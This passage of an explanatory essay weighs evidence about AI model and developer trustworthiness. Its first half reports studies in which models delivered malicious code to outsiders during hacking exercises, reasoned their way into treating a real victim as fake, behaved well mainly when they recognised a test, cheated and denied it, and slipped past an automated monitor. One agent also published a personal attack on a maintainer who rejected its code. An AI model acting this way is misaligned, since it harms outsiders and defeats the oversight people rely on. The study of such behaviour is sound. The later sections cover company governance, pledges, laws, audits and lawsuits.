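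Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training worked better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks, and that the model engaged in a kind of "motivated reasoning". When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that he wasn't. For example, 12% of its answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model that June. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. Confusion alone should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the Institute had little information about how Anthropic trained the model, so its evidence about the cause is indirect.

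Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

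Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target and a temptation to attack somebody else. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't go through with the attack, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
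|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
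| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same perfect score, but it means different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. Later OpenAI models did attack more often.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. This may be because Anthropic's training has improved, or because the newer models more often recognised that researchers were testing their alignment and behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, much less often than the newer models did. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute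 disagree about whether training or awareness explains it.

Opus 5 would have to suspect a test almost every time for test awareness to explain the whole difference. Suppose it attacked at Mythos 5's rate of 60% when it suspected nothing, and never attacked when it suspected a test. It would then have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs for its overall rate to be 1%. If it suspected a test in only 90% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 10%, which is worrying but much lower than 60%. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, though its size is unknown.

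Counting only the runs in which a model wrote nothing about being tested isn't enough to judge whether it is trustworthy, because its silence is poor evidence that it didn't notice the test or couldn't have. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, even though it had rarely mentioned this while working.

A model that suspects its environment is fake can also look worse than it is, because it may attack expecting no victims. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that this belief may explain some of its attacks. They remain concerned because the model often reasoned about the scope of the exercise and went ahead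 anyway. It also often asked for permission, then treated an automated message as authorisation.

They are right to be concerned, because models are sometimes wrong about what is real. Mythos 5, for example, thought a real maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real. A model that follows the rules only when it thinks its actions have consequences will sometimes break the rules when its actions do have consequences.

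### What each kind of evidence says about unobserved conduct

A model's own account of how it would behave is the weakest evidence of its trustworthiness. Mythos 5 condemned attacks that it later carried out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in another of the Institute's studies had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

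Varied audits are better because each new kind of situation can rule out dispositions that earlier ones couldn't. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, separate audits showed that an improvement was limited to the test. But results may not carry over to situations the audits didn't cover. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier Institute study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed case of four models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. That is encouraging about coding assistants but provides little evidence about hacking exercises. And if a model recognises every audit, ten clean results provide little more evidence than one, just as ten neighbours who repeat one customer's opinion add little to it.

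Records of real use avoid much of this problem, since models usually see fewer signs that they are being tested. They can also reveal conduct that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer for a widely used software library rejected an autonomous AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review meant to catch such problems.

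A small number of violations in a large set of records can be falsely reassuring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million records of its models' internal activity, including tests and training. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. But in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity or reason to break in. When the Institute gave Mythos 5 a hard hacking task and an internet connection, the model overstepped in about one run in five. The rate that matters is violations per real opportunity, and real opportunities are much harder to count.

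Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records but overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's automated monitor probably wouldn't have flagged what Mythos 5 did in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. The developer also holds most of these records, so outsiders usually have to rely on its account of what they contain.

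Interpretability research could in principle provide the most direct evidence, because it examines the model itself as well as its conduct. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved more often in some tests after researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests. Such experiments help assess whether a newer model's good conduct depends on its knowing that it is being tested. But the methods are still unreliable. Wen and colleagues found that a technique that can detect models deliberately trained to deceive failed to detect misleading answers that came from training on human approval. Finding no sign of a problem inside a model may therefore only mean that researchers looked for the wrong pattern.

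## Judging whether an AI developer is trustworthy

Most of what outsiders know about an AI model comes from the company that trained it, so anyone judging the model also has to judge the company.

### What a company is disposed to do

A company's disposition to keep a rule depends on its incentives, staff and governance (who makes its decisions and who can overrule them). Suppose a company promises never to release a model that fails its safety tests. Its safety team would block 90% of failing models, but the chief executive would overrule the team half the time when a release is worth a lot of money. The company would then keep its promise for only 45% of the failing models that are worth a lot of money. Even if the team blocked every failing model, that figure would rise only to 50%.

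Outsiders often can't tell who makes the final decisions at an AI company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had a panel of experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The report recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

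A developer's past conduct is a weaker guide to what it will do next if its incentives or governance have changed, or if its senior staff have left. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes how it created a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, in which investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. A restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the cap, so investors now have more to gain if OpenAI puts profit first. This doesn't show that OpenAI became less trustworthy, because a company can keep its promises under either structure.

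### Services mistaken for friends

The security researcher Bruce Schneier thinks people misunderstand what kind of trust a company can deserve. His *AI and Trust* (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technology. Someone who wants a parcel delivered across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. She trusts her friend's character and the post office's predictable service.

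People use the word "trust" for both friends and companies, and Schneier argues that this leads them to treat companies as friends. He says companies are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with" and profit from the confusion. He expects AI to make the confusion worse, because chatbots talk like people, learn intimate details about their users and may become hard to avoid. He calls such chatbots double agents. If one recommends a hotel, the user can't easily tell whether it did so because the hotel is the best deal for her or because the hotel paid the AI company.

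One objection is that companies can make commitments, and on Katherine Hawley's account, keeping them is enough to be trustworthy, even without affection. A bank that promises a fixed interest rate owes its customers that rate, and they can reasonably feel betrayed if it doesn't pay it. A company's commitments can also outlast the people who made them.

Schneier's description of corporate conduct is also too sweeping. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. Schneier could reply that the refusal may have won enough goodwill among staff and customers to be worth the money, and one decision isn't enough to tell which motive mattered.

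According to the same report, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Even if the use complied with the wording of the rule, a company can't tell whether the rule achieved its purpose without knowing how the customer used its model.

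Schneier's warning to users holds despite the objection about commitments, because a company that keeps every promise still has no duty to put a user's interests first unless it has promised to or the law requires it.

### The company and its model

Trusting a developer is different from trusting its model. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. An honest developer can release a model that misbehaves, because training methods are unreliable. For example, Anthropic published an account of Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders. That openness is evidence in the company's favour, but it doesn't make the model safer.

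A company that misleads customers about privacy may still sell a model that translates accurately. A bilingual customer can check the translation herself but can't see what the company does with her documents.

Duenser and Douglas use this difference to explain why people use products from companies they distrust. Users may have seen the product work, trust the regulations it has to meet, or have an employer who requires it. ChatGPT's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its users trust OpenAI.

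A customer's judgement of an AI model should depend partly on her judgement of its developer. The developer can change the model after she has tested it, so her good opinion of the current version is a reason to rely on later versions only if she also trusts the developer. If she distrusts the developer, she should also discount any evidence that comes only from the developer. Duenser and Douglas point out that when a company explains how its system reached an answer, users have to trust that the explanation is accurate. Letting outsiders inspect the system itself reduces the need for that trust.

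### The rules developers are known to be under

Companies write some of the rules themselves. A published safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Other rules are pledges to governments. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

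Three American states have also passed laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the laws' main requirements for large developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
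| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

An AI developer can rewrite its own framework, which it can't do with a law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute's reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost". Changing a policy openly is more honest than secretly breaking it. But a promise is supposed to hold even when keeping it becomes inconvenient, and people can't rely much on a pledge that the company can withdraw at that point.

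The companies have a reasonable argument for changing their minds. If one developer pauses alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said they could support a pause that other leading developers joined. This position resembles that of Gauthier's conditional cooperators, who can be trustworthy if others know their conditions. But the companies' proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so nobody could show that a company had broken its word.

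### Public opinion and scored pledges

In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of American adults and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, though its question covered all businesses, not just AI developers. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) attributes public scepticism to selective disclosure, such as naming broad categories of training data while withholding the details.

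These polls measure attitudes toward companies as a group. To compare individual companies, researchers have scored what each has done to keep its pledges.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

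The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, so a company could keep a commitment privately and still score nothing. Some secrecy is sensible, since details of how a company guards its model weights might help a thief. The scoring could also be generous. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images earned points for watermarking them. Under the rule-keeping definition, those companies should not have been scored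 on watermarking at all, because the rule did not apply to them.

The first two scorers agreed on 76% of the 480 initial scores. They would have agreed on about 50% if each had awarded points at random with even odds. Many of the questions therefore left room for judgement, and differences of a point or two between companies mean little.

The AI Safety Index covers more recent conduct and relies more on expert opinion. Seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Their grades convert to a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares the four developers that appear in both studies.

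| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 (D+) |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for AI systems that might escape human control.

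The Index has its own weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it couldn't verify the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful, so a company that lied convincingly could earn a good grade. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company could follow every rule it is under and still do poorly on two of the indicators, which are whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

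Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These views might explain why all the grades were low, but they less obviously explain the large gaps between companies. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about controls, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a full safety framework.

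Both studies found large differences between companies, which the polls' single question about "US companies" can't capture. Neither study can show what a company would do if keeping a pledge meant losing the lead.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Employees have some information about an AI developer that outsiders lack. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

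OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more work on security.

The employees' account deserves some weight because they risked their jobs to give it and a halt to training could hurt them financially. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, and two dozen people may be repeating the views of a few colleagues who have worked with the models directly. The article is good evidence that some employees at both companies have serious doubts, though it can't show what share of them do.

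The replies are weak evidence too, since an untrustworthy company could also say that it might slow down. Anthropic's delay would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm when it happened, how long it lasted and what the company gave up. Both companies had kept their strongest models internal, which they may have done out of caution, to save computing power or to keep their methods from competitors. Either company will face a harder test if it has a profitable model that its own safety staff oppose releasing and a competitor has just released something similar.

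### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about the chatbot's safety and failed to adequately disclose known risks.

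Florida sued OpenAI in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the state Attorney General's Office accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply most fully. The company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

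An average can hide the users the states are most worried about. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

The lawsuits claim that ChatGPT harmed people and that OpenAI deceived them, and the two claims need different evidence. The first is about the product, while the second depends on what OpenAI knew at the time and what it told the public. A company can sell a risky product honestly, as makers of climbing equipment do, or exaggerate the safety of a fairly safe one. OpenAI's statement mostly describes its protections, which are relevant to the claim of harm. Internal documents would be the best evidence on whether OpenAI deceived people, and the lawsuits may uncover more of them.

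The suits alone don't show that OpenAI is less trustworthy than its competitors. No court has yet tested their allegations, and seven of the eight attorneys general, all but Arizona's, are Republicans. ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, according to the states, so OpenAI would face more complaints than a smaller developer even if their products were equally safe. Families have also brought wrongful-death claims against Google over its chatbot. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious harm among similar users of each product and what each company told those users.

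### What a dishonest company would have to pay

A signal of trustworthiness is reliable only if an untrustworthy company wouldn't find it worth sending. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that public commitments to ethics aren't enough on their own, because anyone can publish them. Rosenstock also points out that a company can send a low-effort signal without changing its conduct, while a signal that takes substantial resources may leave it unable to compete.

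In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make their statements more informative by including claims that other people could check. They suggested supporting those claims with outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents and better ways of measuring computing power. A dishonest company can say "We take privacy seriously" without fear of being caught, but if it says "We delete every conversation after 30 days, and this auditor may inspect our servers" and keeps the conversations, the auditor could find them.

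#### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Whistleblower protection makes secrets riskier to keep. If 20 employees know about a concealed failure and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10%, that rises to 88%. These figures assume that employees decide independently. A company could respond by telling fewer people. If only five know, the chance falls to 41%, though keeping safety problems from most of the staff would probably make them harder to fix.

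A written whistleblowing policy isn't enough if employees don't believe in it. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable but says Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. In a separate dispute over a hacking incident, a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General asked OpenAI to preserve its records and ensure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing.

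When incident reporting is voluntary, an honest developer that reports its failures looks worse than one that hides them. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, but the total depends on how many people use AI and how willing they are to report problems, as well as on how often AI fails.

Mandatory reporting helps if hiding an incident costs more than disclosing it. New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue brings in about every 18 hours. If hiding an incident saved such a company $20 million in sales and carried a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make hiding it unprofitable. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the fine, so the law may deter more than its fines alone would. At the federal level, the White House's Super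 Intelligence Force gave the official Emil Michael the job of establishing ways to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

#### Outside audits

The Super Intelligence Force has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reported that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

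Hiring an auditor costs little compared with training a model, so meeting the deadline will barely distinguish one company from another. A dishonest developer could look for a lenient auditor, show it only favourable records and publish only the parts of the report it likes. An audit would be much riskier for such a company if somebody else chose the auditor, and if the auditor could inspect any record without notice and publish its findings. Those powers could harm an honest company too, since auditors might leak trade secrets or delay releases. The same conditions should apply to all six companies so that the public can compare their results.

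#### Who controls the company

Governance can change both what a company does and what outsiders believe about it. Fortune described Anthropic's structure in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

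This structure makes it harder for shareholders to force a release that the founders think is dangerous, but also to stop the founders from doing something dangerous themselves. The trust is a check on the founders only if its members are independent, get accurate information and are willing to use their power. The company can also amend the trust. The structure is therefore most reassuring to people who already think the founders and trustees are trustworthy, and it gives others little new evidence.

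Schneier puts less hope in companies' own arrangements. He wants governments to regulate the people and companies behind AI, with penalties large enough to make trustworthy conduct worthwhile. He also wants universities, nonprofits or governments to build public models, so that people who distrust every company have an alternative. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would partly implement his first proposal by creating a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Such laws would make developers more reliable, though not necessarily more trustworthy.

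### Well-placed trust

Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be to trust people and institutions that are trustworthy and not others, rather than to increase trust in general, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, would have been better off trusting him less. Governments and companies often talk about building public trust in AI, but by O'Neill's argument, more trust would do harm if the AI were untrustworthy.

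Suppose four of ten developers are trustworthy and the public can't tell which. If each person trusts any given developer 30% of the time, 54% of their judgements are right (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7). An advertising campaign that raised trust in every developer to 60% would double the trust measured in polls but lower the share of right judgements to 48%.

O'Neill advises anyone who wants to be trusted to give others evidence they can assess, and to accept some vulnerability in return for theirs. A shop that accepts returns without asking questions does this, since it loses money if the goods are bad. AI companies often do the opposite. Carson and colleagues observe that these companies market their systems as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures. A developer could follow the shop's example by agreeing to pay for specified kinds of harm. A developer that knew its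 model was dangerous would expect to pay far more under such an agreement than one whose model was as safe as it claimed.
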